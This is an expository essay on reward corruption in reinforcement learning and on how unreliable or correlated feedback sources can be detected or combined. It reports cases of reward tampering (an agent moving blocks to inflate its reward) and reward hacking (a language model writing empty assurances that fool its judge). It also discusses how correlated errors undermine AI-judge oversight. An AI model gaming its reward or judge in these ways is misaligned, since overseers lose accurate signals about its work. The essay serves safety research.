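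| What goes wrong | Would testing the laboratory's equipment reveal it? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The log from the shower is false | No | A description from an independent source |
| The answer changes on its way to the robot | Yes | Repairing the equipment |
| The engineer misjudges the shower | No | More expertise or time, or help with the evaluation |

The engineer can avoid relying on the log by visiting the shower herself. The robot could also describe standing under running water and ask her how good or bad that would be. She can answer from what she knows about water and electronics, without any data from the shower. But the description, like a story, may leave out a detail that matters.

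Accurate records can leave out such details too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes cases where what the human evaluator sees does not determine an example's value. On video, for example, the kitchen with the gas leak may look identical to a safe one. An evaluator who has only the videos must then give both the same reward, so if the true rewards are 0 and 1, at least one rating will be off by at least 0.5. The evaluator could tell the kitchens apart with a gas detector, but not by watching more carefully.

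### Feedback on hypothetical situations

A person can also evaluate a situation that has never occurred. Leike, Krueger and colleagues discuss this as part of reward modelling, in which a program learns to predict a user's evaluations and an agent learns from those predictions. They point out that feedback on an agent's own behaviour always comes after the fact, so to prevent a disaster, the user has to convey that an outcome is bad before it happens.

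They suggest that a model of the environment could generate hypothetical scenes for the user to judge. They also expect difficulties, since scenes far from the model's data might lack important details or make no sense to a person. Describing the situations in words might therefore be more practical.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built an early system of this kind, called ReQueST. It works in four steps:

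1. A program learns from recorded data how the environment responds to actions.
2. It invents short sequences of behaviour. Some are ones whose reward it is unsure about, some are ones it rates very high or very low, and some are unlike anything it has shown the user before.
3. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program updates its reward model.
4. Once the user is satisfied, an agent plans its actions in the real environment using that reward model.

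This is decoupled feedback, because the user evaluates states that the agent is not in and may never have visited. Reddy and colleagues tested it with simulated users, programs that knew the true reward. In one experiment, an agent moved across a square that contained a goal and a trap. The agent started in the corner farthest from the trap during training, and in the corner nearest the trap during the final test. In two comparison methods, the user evaluated only states that the agent reached during training. These methods learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed in 75 percent of the tests. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

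The sequences with the highest predicted reward exposed errors in the reward model. Early on, the model wrongly predicted a higher reward for going past the goal, towards the far corner, than for reaching it. ReQueST therefore generated hypothetical states in that corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral, which allowed the program to correct the error before any agent could act on it.

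The test favoured ReQueST in some ways. Reddy and colleagues gave the program the rules of movement instead of making it learn them, and the simulated user never made a mistake. When the agent started from the same point in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated arena so that a program could learn to generate realistic video of it. Rating the generated clips took another 10 hours. The agent's task was to collect three apples. In one version of the arena it could fall off the edge, and an ordinary reinforcement learner fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by the contractors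 while they were exploring. However, the resulting agent collected only two apples on average, while the ordinary learner collected all three.

A second version of the arena resembles the robot's shower. It follows the REALab design, so the distance between two blocks determined the reward that an ordinary learner received. The learner pushed the blocks apart, which kept its observed reward high for the rest of the episode, and it barely learned to collect apples. The ReQueST agent was the only one that could do the task. It took its reward from a model trained on people's ratings, so moving the blocks could not raise that reward.

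This success relied on people knowing about the fault in advance. Rahtz and colleagues had told the contractors to give a low rating to any clip in which the agent came close to a block. The researchers acknowledge that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people cannot recognise. The clips also came from a program trained on camera images, so if a camera had failed in part of the arena, the contractors would have rated a false picture of it.

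### Trusted evaluations in language-model training

Developers of language models face the problem that Amodei and colleagues described. A second model can judge millions of answers cheaply, but known correct answers and careful human judgements are scarce. Recent work uses a small number of these trusted evaluations to keep the second model's rewards accurate.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that a judge model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30 percent to over 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model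 had learned to write empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which led the judge to accept wrong solutions.

Rentschler and Roberts tried two remedies. The first, averaging the rewards from four different judges, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model found wording that most of the judges accepted, so a majority vote would have failed as well. The second was to add a few trusted evaluations by showing the judge the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10 percent of the problems and fell slightly when it had answers to only 1 percent.

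To explain why 1 percent is enough, Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor how the judge assesses correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also contribute. Suppose an empty assurance raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99, which adds about 0.095 to the reward. When the judge has the correct answer and detects that the solution is wrong, the probability might fall to 1 in 100,000, for a reward of −11.5. If this happens on 1 percent of problems, it lowers the average reward by 0.115, which is more than the assurance adds. The model cannot avoid the penalty by behaving well only on those problems, because it cannot identify them.

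Other work also finds that models can train well with correct answers for only a small share of problems. *TraPO* (2025) reports that training with 10 percent of the labelled data performs nearly as well as fully supervised training. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled problems to learn how a model's correct and incorrect attempts differ, then uses this to decide how far to trust the rewards that the model gives itself. With 10 percent of the labels, the method did better than fully supervised training.

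Each trusted label is about the answer the model has just given, as with random labels, and affects other problems only because the model generalises. These results support using scarce trusted evaluations, but they do not test Theorem 19 because none of this is decoupled feedback in the exact sense.

Trusted labels can also be used to correct statistically for an AI judge's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adds to a standard training method a correction based on the differences between human and AI labels. For example, suppose an AI judge approves 80 percent of 10,000 answers. People check 200 of them and approve 63 percent, while the judge approved 78 percent of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is about 15 percentage points too high, so the best estimate of the human approval rate for the full set is 65 percent.

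An average correction like this can hide large differences between cases. For example, the judge might be accurate on most topics but badly wrong on one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which is about ranking models rather than training them, deals with a similar problem by giving the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. In simulations, the average weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one.

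Rare errors are harder to catch than the empty assurances, which appeared in so many solutions that even a small random sample of known answers exposed them. If a trick works in only one episode in 10,000 and people evaluate 1 percent of episodes at random, they can expect to see it once in a million episodes. By then the agent may have learned to seek out the situations where it works.

Choosing what to evaluate makes better use of the same effort. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a present-day form of requested labels, selecting which unlabelled problems to send for correct answers when the budget is limited. To catch a rare trick, people could start with the situations that have the highest predicted reward, as ReQueST did with some of its hypothetical sequences.

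## Working out which source is wrong

If two readings of a room's reward conflict, at least one of them is corrupt, but the robot must still work out which to discard. It can sometimes do this by ignoring every reading from a state it already knows is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues mention this refinement but do not develop it.

### Excluding an exposed observer

Suppose q is 1, so at most one room is corrupt. The robot can read the cellar's reward from three rooms but the attic's reward from only two.

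| Where the robot is | Reading for the cellar | Reading for the attic |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.3 | # |
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 |

The attic readings alone are inconclusive, because either could be false. But the kitchen and the hall give the same value for the cellar, and the shower gives a different one, so the shower must be the one corrupt room. The hall's reading of the attic is therefore correct, and the attic is worth 0.6.

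Once the robot has exposed k corrupt rooms, at most q − k of the others can be corrupt, so a vote among more than 2(q − k) of them is certain to be right. In the 1,000-room house with up to 20 corrupt rooms, the robot at first needs 41 observers for each reward. After exposing five corrupt rooms, it needs 31 observers from the other rooms, and after exposing all 20, it needs only one.

Identifying one corrupt room can also help identify another. With q = 2, suppose five rooms report on the cellar and only the shower disagrees. The shower must be corrupt, which leaves at most one other corrupt room. The kitchen, the hall and the garage report on the attic, and the garage disagrees with the other two. Before the shower was identified, the kitchen and the hall could both have been corrupt. Now at most one of them can be, so the garage must be the second corrupt room. The robot can then accept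 a reading from any other room, even if no second room confirms it.

Sometimes the robot can identify the corrupt room without a majority. Let q be 1 again, so at most one room is corrupt, and suppose the shower disagrees with the kitchen about the cellar and with the hall about the attic, and no other room reports on either. If the shower were sound, the kitchen and the hall would both be corrupt, which would exceed the limit, so the shower must be corrupt. In general, any room that disagrees with more than q other rooms must be corrupt, even if each disagreement is about a different reward.

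This reasoning works only because the shower's wrong reading for the cellar exposed it as corrupt. If the shower had correctly read 0.3 for the cellar and been wrong only about the attic, the robot could not have chosen between the two attic readings. The same ambiguity can arise for any state that has 2q or fewer observers, none of them safe. The observers can be split into two groups of at most q rooms each, and if the groups disagree only about that state, either group could be the corrupt one. So even with exclusion, 2q or fewer such observers cannot be enough by themselves. The designers would also need to know something about the faults, for instance that a short circuit distorts every reading taken in the room.

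Excluding a source also spreads mistakes. Suppose the designers set q to 1, but the kitchen and the hall both give the same false reading for the cellar, perhaps because of a common cause. The robot will then exclude the shower, whose reading was correct, and trust the hall's reading for the attic as well.

### Weighing sources by how often they err

A Bayesian agent does not have to accept or reject a source outright. It starts with a prior over reward functions R and multiplies in the probability of each reading:

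p(R | readings) ∝ p(R) · p(reading 1 | R) · p(reading 2 | R) · …

Suppose the cellar is worth either 0 or 1, and the agent considers these equally likely. The designers believe that a reading taken in the kitchen or the hall has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and a reading taken in the study has a 10 percent chance. The kitchen and the hall both give 1, while the study gives 0. If the true reward is 1, the probability of these readings is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.049. If it is 0, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.081. The agent therefore assigns a 62 percent probability to a reward of 0, because the study's more reliable reading outweighs the other two.

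That conclusion depends on the assumed error rates. If the designers had set the study's error rate at 20 percent, the same readings would have made a reward of 1 more likely, with a probability of 58 percent. *REALab* describes this as the main challenge for Bayesian approaches. Designers have to choose the error model in advance, because learning it from data would require comparing the readings with true rewards, which the agent never sees. Many common error models also leave out the agent's current state, so they cannot represent a fault that occurs only in the shower.

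Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use the Bayesian rule to combine four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and interventions that stop the agent. Each has its own formula for how a person with a given reward function would behave. When comparing two sequences of behaviour with total rewards R₁ and R₂, the person prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

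where β describes how consistently the person follows the reward. If the first sequence is worth 2 more than the second, the person chooses it 88 percent of the time when β is 1, but only 55 percent of the time when β is 0.1. The same choice is thus strong evidence under one assumption and almost worthless under the other.

Combining several kinds of feedback produced better inferred rewards than using one kind, and the resulting policies coped better with changes in the environment. The kinds complement each other. For example, a stop shows that the agent was doing badly, and a demonstration can show what it should have done instead. But the method assumes that each formula describes the person fairly well, and that the kinds of feedback are independent of each other given the reward function. Those assumptions don't cover cases such as a camera that misreports what people do in one particular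 room.

### Two confident sources in conflict

Error models cause the most trouble when two sources are confident but incompatible. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words infers with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her actions infers the same about cake. At least one of these programs has a bad model of Alice. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat healthily and failing.

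Multiplying the probabilities handles this badly, because every candidate reward function is very unlikely according to one source or the other. Suppose one source gives a reward of 3 for cake and the other gives 0, and the agent assumes that each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With no strong prior, its combined estimate is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. It would have reached the same estimate with the same confidence if both sources had given 1.5.

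Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not try to decide which source is right. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a range of reward functions that are compatible with behaviour between the two:

1. It simulates agents that pursue each source's reward function and records what they do.
2. It mixes the two sets of recordings in a random proportion.
3. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the mixture.
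4. It repeats this with other proportions.

They prove that an agent following any of these reward functions earns at least as much true reward, on average, as it would by following the worse of the two sources. This is modest protection, since both sources may be bad.

To test the method, they built a toy kitchen in which an agent can turn flour into dough and then the dough into cake or toast. It can also turn the flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. One source gave a reward of 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The agent's planner penalised actions that would make it harder to pursue any of the candidate reward functions later.

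When the researchers added the two reward functions together, the agent made cake or toast. With MIRD, it made dough, which can be used for either. A more cautious variant, MIRD-IF, allows for each source being right about some foods and wrong about others. Alice might then want neither cake nor toast, in which case pasta would be best, so the agent left the flour alone. MIRD-IF protects against more kinds of error, but its agent gets less done.

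A robot with only two conflicting readings is in much the same position. It can do whatever is useful under either reading, avoid steps it cannot undo, and ask someone before going further.

### Learning how far to trust each source

With more sources, a program can try to learn how reliable each one is from how well they agree. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this for experts who compare pairs of behaviours. Its method uses the same formula for comparisons, but replaces β with a separate trust value for each expert, which it learns together with the reward function. The program largely ignores an expert whose trust value is near zero. If the value is negative, it reverses the expert's answers, so someone who is consistently wrong becomes a useful source.

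But the data cannot show which experts are wrong. The formula depends only on the trust value multiplied by the difference in reward. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves these products unchanged, so three honest experts and one contrary expert fit the data as well as three contrary experts and one honest one. This is the earlier mirror-image argument applied to experts instead of states.

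Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by starting with equal trust in every expert and no difference in reward between behaviours. The program's first step then follows the majority, and later steps reinforce that choice. It found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. Across all possible mixtures of ten reliable, adversarial and purely random experts, it was right about 99 percent of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. When the program started with large random rewards instead, its success rate with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert fell to 36 percent.

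The method also worked for training a controller. In one simulated robot-arm task with one adversarial expert out of four, the robot succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. The best competing method succeeded about half as often as this method. No two experts judged the same pair of behaviours, so the program could not settle any single question by majority vote. It could compare the experts only because it fitted one reward model to all their answers.

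A single trust value does not suit an expert who is right about kitchens and wrong about showers. Treating each observing room as a separate expert would match the robot's problem more closely. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information to settle the overall direction, and a reading from a safe state could provide that information.

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, start from outside information of this kind. Their algorithm, REPaIR, assumes that the robot has a correct reward function, but one that gives a substantial reward only when the robot finishes the task. A person or a sensor comments on each step along the way, which speeds up learning if the comments are right. REPaIR checks the comments against how each attempt turns out:

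1. For each combination of state, action and comment, it records the highest total reward of any attempt that included it.
2. It rescales these totals to run from 0 to 1. If they range from −10 to 90 and the best attempt that included a certain step earned 85, that step scores 0.95.
3. Praise for the step gets a trust of 0.95, while criticism gets 0.05.
4. The robot keeps comments whose trust is above an upper threshold, reverses those below a lower one and ignores the rest.

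In simulation, an agent learned to sort objects into two bins while the researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback across six levels, from 0 to 100 percent. They added REPaIR to three existing algorithms, each of which has a setting for how far to trust feedback, and compared it with ten fixed values of that setting. For one algorithm, REPaIR did at least as well as most of the fixed values at all six levels. For the other two, it did so at every level except perfect feedback, where checking the feedback only hindered learning.

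They also tried REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera system. The arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of its positions, so the errors depended on where the arm was, as in sensory corruption. REPaIR's total reward over training averaged 1,788, compared with 1,680 for high fixed trust and 1,027 for low fixed trust. With only five runs of each, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

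The robot could tell whether it had grasped the cup by checking whether its gripper had closed completely. The robot in the shower has no such test, because its only measure of success is the reading in doubt. REPaIR uses a trustworthy source to repair an unreliable one, so it does not help an agent without a trustworthy source.

### Detecting corruption without a second source

Some methods look for signs of corruption in the data from a single source. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) proposes monitoring how a learner's beliefs change as it receives feedback, and adjusting its trust in that feedback accordingly. In one experiment, a learner's performance recovered while an internal signal of its uncertainty remained abnormal, so performance alone would not have revealed the problem. The approach works only if internal signals follow enough of a pattern over time to indicate whether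 the feedback is credible, which researchers would have to establish for each application.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, instead compare each reading with those of nearby states. They assume that the true reward changes gradually from state to state, while corruption produces sudden spikes. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true reward must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast it can change:

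|Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two observed rewards differ by more than the distance between their states, at least one of the states is corrupt. To work out which, Mancuso and colleagues add a second assumption. Each corrupt state must conflict with the sound states more than any sound state conflicts with all the states together. They measure this by the number of conflicts or by their total size. The algorithm then works as follows:

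1. Measure how much each state conflicts with all the others, and sort the states from most to least.
2. Go down the list and mark each state as corrupt if it still conflicts with a state that is not marked.
3. Stop at the first state that has no such conflict.

They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The goal, in the top left corner, has a reward of 10, and the reward falls gradually to 6 along the two far edges. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but give a reading of 11. Distance is the number of steps between two tiles. For example, the top right corner conflicts with the tile beside it because their readings of 11 and 7 differ by 4 and they are only one step apart. Each false corner conflicts with eight tiles, and no other tile conflicts with more than two. The algorithm therefore marks the two corners first, then stops because no conflicts remain.

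The agent replaces each false reading with the lowest value that the Lipschitz condition allows, given the sound tiles. For the top right corner this is 6, since the tile one step beside it is worth 7. In this case the replacement equals the true reward. During training, the agent did not have the whole grid in advance and applied the algorithm to the tiles it visited on each attempt.

| Agent | Average observed return | Average true return | Attempts needed |
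|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the corrupt readings | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| Trained on the corrupt readings, with detection | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |
| Trained on the true reward | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |

The agent with detection learned the best policy but needed 1.81 times as much training as the one that saw the true reward. On a second grid, where false readings also lay on the way to the goal, the returns were the same and the ratio was 2.08. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these training times are noisy.

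This method needs no second observer, because every sound neighbour limits what a tile's reward can be. The information comes instead from the distance function, which the designers have to get right. This can be hard. In the robot's shower example, the reward may be 0.9 just outside the water and 0 under it, so the designers must set the distance between these two states to at least 0.9. A false reading of 1 in the shower then differs from its neighbour by only 0.1, and the algorithm does not detect the error. If the designers set a shorter distance, a correct reading of 0 would look corrupt.

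Gradual corruption also escapes detection. If readings rise by one unit per step as the agent approaches a faulty device, and neighbouring states are one unit apart, no pair of readings breaks the condition. Corruption over a large area can be worse, because the false readings agree with each other and a few sound states at the edge may have the most conflicts. The algorithm would then mark those states as corrupt first.

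Mancuso and colleagues suggest combining their method with human evaluation. The sound states give lower and upper limits on each corrupt state's true reward. If asking a supervisor is expensive, the agent could choose the question that would most reduce the regret still possible within those limits.

### Choosing at random among good states

An agent that cannot identify the corrupt states can still avoid relying entirely on one of them. Everitt and colleagues propose quantilisation, a method from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent visits every state and lists all those with an observed reward of at least δ. It then picks one at random and stays there, so a corrupt state with a perfect score is only one of many candidates.

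The guarantee uses the assumptions from the example with eight risky states: at most q states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay where it likes. With |S| states in total, at least (1 − δ)|S| of them have a true reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is therefore at most q / ((1 − δ)|S|), and any other state on the list is worth at least δ. A high threshold makes the sound candidates better but leaves fewer of them, which raises the chance of picking a corrupt one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a long-run regret per step of at most

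1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one room in a 1,000-room house is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 rooms are truly that good. The bound on regret is about 0.06.

In the grid experiment with one false tile and four goal tiles, the quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had an average true reward of 0.765, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning. Their observed rewards were almost the same, at 0.915 and 0.924. Results varied widely between runs, as expected when a single random choice decides where the agent stays. With only one goal tile, the quantilising agent's average true reward fell to 0.049. It would have been about 0.45 if the agent had been equally likely to choose the goal and the false tile, so evidently it was not.

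Adding randomness to the agent's actions does not give the same protection. If nine doors lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a robot that picks a door at random will usually end up in the shower. A quantilising robot picks between the two rooms at random, so it has an even chance of reaching the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues also define a version of the quantilising agent for environments where it cannot earn reward by staying in one place. This version chooses among policies that collect their reward from different states, but its guarantee is often much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

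They leave open whether quantilisation would have a stronger guarantee when an agent can check some rewards but not enough to recover them all. Judging by the formula, even partial checking could help a great deal. With 20 corrupt rooms out of 1,000, the bound is 0.26. If the robot could identify 19 of them and drop them from its list, and good rooms were equally common among the rest, the bound would fall to about 0.06.

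## Sources that share a corrupting cause

Most methods for finding a faulty source start from a conflict, such as two readings that differ. If every source gives the same false reading, no conflict arises. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without a limit on corruption, the agent cannot distinguish this case from a world where every reading is true.

Disagreement is therefore more informative to the robot than agreement. Conflicting readings always reveal an error, but if the kitchen and the hall both give 1 for the shower, their agreement is evidence that the value is correct only to the extent that one reading could have been wrong while the other was right. Two strangers who each inspected the shower would have to make the same mistake separately to agree on a wrong answer, but if the person in the hall is repeating what the person in the kitchen told her, one mistake makes both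 readings wrong.

A shared corrupting cause bears on the 2017 report's hopeful claim that agents drawing on several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest. Everitt and colleagues note that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' evaluations, all at once. An agent that did the same would meet the conditions of Theorem 19 more easily. They add that combining kinds of evidence may also help manage errors that do not come from the agent's sensors.

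A new source of evidence adds arrows to the observation graph, but it can also add corrupt states, because under Assumption 12′ one false reading is enough to make a room corrupt. Suppose the robot starts listening to a radio station that broadcasts the same false story about the shower to 41 rooms. All 41 rooms become corrupt. The shower now has more observers, but the designers also have to assume a much higher q.

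### Where common causes enter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be statistically dependent even when no vote influences another. People who vote in secret and never discuss the question may still have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. If one of them is wrong, that is evidence that something misled them all, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

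The robot's sources can share a cause in several places.

| Where the cause enters | Example | What it makes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Ann thinks standing in the shower is good for the robot | Her demonstrations, stories and evaluations |
| A widespread belief about one state | Everyone in the house thinks so | Every human account of the shower, in every room |
| Shared equipment or records | Water damages the shower's camera and log | Everything that people or programs infer from them |
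| Shared training data | Several language models learned from the same false web pages | Each model's answer about showers |

A mistaken belief of Ann's would affect her demonstrations, stories and evaluations alike, so comparing them would not expose it. Other human errors affect only some kinds of evidence. A smoker who wishes to quit gives a misleading demonstration, but she may answer correctly when someone asks what she wants. Comparing her answer with her actions would then expose the error, because the two disagree.

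A false belief about the shower that everyone shares breaks Assumption 12′ in the same way as the informant who overrates the shower, because both put a false reading in every room.

Redundant hardware can have the same problem. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. The agent can also be a common cause if it can influence what its sources report.

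### What a shared cause does to a vote

Suppose five sources each answer a yes-or-no question about the shower, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong is

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86 percent. Now suppose that half of each source's errors come from a single cause, which operates 5 percent of the time and makes all five wrong at once. The rest of the time, each source errs independently with a probability p. To keep its total error rate at 10 percent, 0.05 + 0.95p must equal 0.1, so p is 1/19, or about 5.3 percent. The majority is then wrong whenever the shared cause operates, and very occasionally when it does not:

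0.05 + 0.95 · 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

The error rate is now 5.1 percent, about six times as high, although no individual source has become less accurate. Adding sources hardly helps.

| Number of sources | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.004% |

No number of further sources can bring the last column below 5 percent, provided that the shared cause affects them as well.

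The shared cause also changes how much confidence each result deserves. With independent errors, a unanimous answer from five sources is wrong about once in 59,000 cases, but with the shared cause it is wrong 6.5 percent of the time. A four-to-one majority is wrong only about once in 5,800 cases, because a dissenting source means that the shared cause is not operating. Even a three-to-two majority, which is wrong 5.3 percent of the time, is slightly more reliable than unanimity. Real causes seldom affect every source so completely, but a robot that treats unanimity as the best possible evidence may overlook cases where all its sources have failed together.

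### Juries that see the same evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

Independence is essential to this result. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes an extreme case in which all voters always vote the same way and are right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability p, however many voters there are.

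*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) derives the general form of the 5 percent floor. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, so consulting more jurors does not make it less misleading. In the model, the truth determines the evidence, with some chance of error, and each juror interprets that evidence independently. A juror is competent if she is more likely than not to reach the verdict an ideal observer would reach from the same evidence.

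Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence is misleading in 5 percent of cases and each juror matches the ideal observer 80 percent of the time. A single juror is then right in 77 percent of cases, including a few where she misreads misleading evidence. A larger jury can approach 95 percent but never exceed it, whereas under Condorcet's theorem a large jury of such people would almost always be right. In the journal version, Dietrich and List (2004) add that if the standard of reasonable doubt is strict enough, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt.

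Much of the earlier work on dependent voters concerned opinion leaders, whom other voters tend to follow. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) refines these models by connecting the influence of opinion leaders to standard measures of correlation. According to Dietrich and List, Condorcet's conclusion usually holds in such models if the correlation is not too strong, so the majority's accuracy still approaches certainty as the group grows, but more slowly. Shared evidence is worse because it lowers the limit that accuracy approaches.

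Condorcet's theorem requires voters to err independently and to be right more often than not. Considering each set of circumstances separately may well satisfy the first requirement, because it fixes the common causes of error. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, voters do not meet the second requirement in some circumstances. Suppose people judge ordinary rooms correctly 80 percent of the time, but one room in ten is like the kitchen with the gas leak, and they judge such rooms correctly only 30 percent of the time.

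| People voting | Ordinary rooms | Misleading rooms | All rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% right | 30% right | 75% right |
| 5 | 94% right | 16% right | 86% right |
| Very many | nearly 100% right | almost never right | 90% right |

A larger group does better on average but worse in the rooms that people overrate. An agent that looks for high reward tends to seek out those rooms, so its results may be much worse than the average in the last column.

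### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, several people each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The method relies on the programmers making mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Twenty-seven programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program was tested on a different set of cases so that the test would not filter out the same faults from every program.

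Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been about 127 cases with more than one failure.

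About half of the faults involved two or more programs. These shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, so a common school does not explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

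Voting would still have been useful. Their counts can be used to calculate how well a vote among three programs, chosen at random from the 27, would have done on average.

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs, if failures were independent | 1 |
| Three programs, with the failures that occurred | 37 |

A vote among three programs counts as a failure whenever at least two of them fail. By that count, the vote is about 19 times as reliable as a single program, but it fails over 30 times as often as it would if the programs failed independently. A vote among all 27 would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed together. Each of these faults affected a minority of the programs, unlike the cause in the five-source example.

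Knight and Leveson cautioned that their programs were short, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses those critics of misdescribing their work. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, concluded more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures must be extremely rare, nobody can run enough tests to show that separate programs fail independently. They also found the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

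### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Developers also use panels of models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will have different weaknesses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models and usually with ten options per question, such pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.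 Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, they found that all nine still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Such a judge approves a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice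 version of the test, by 51 percent to 41.

How much a panel of such judges is worth depends on ρ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

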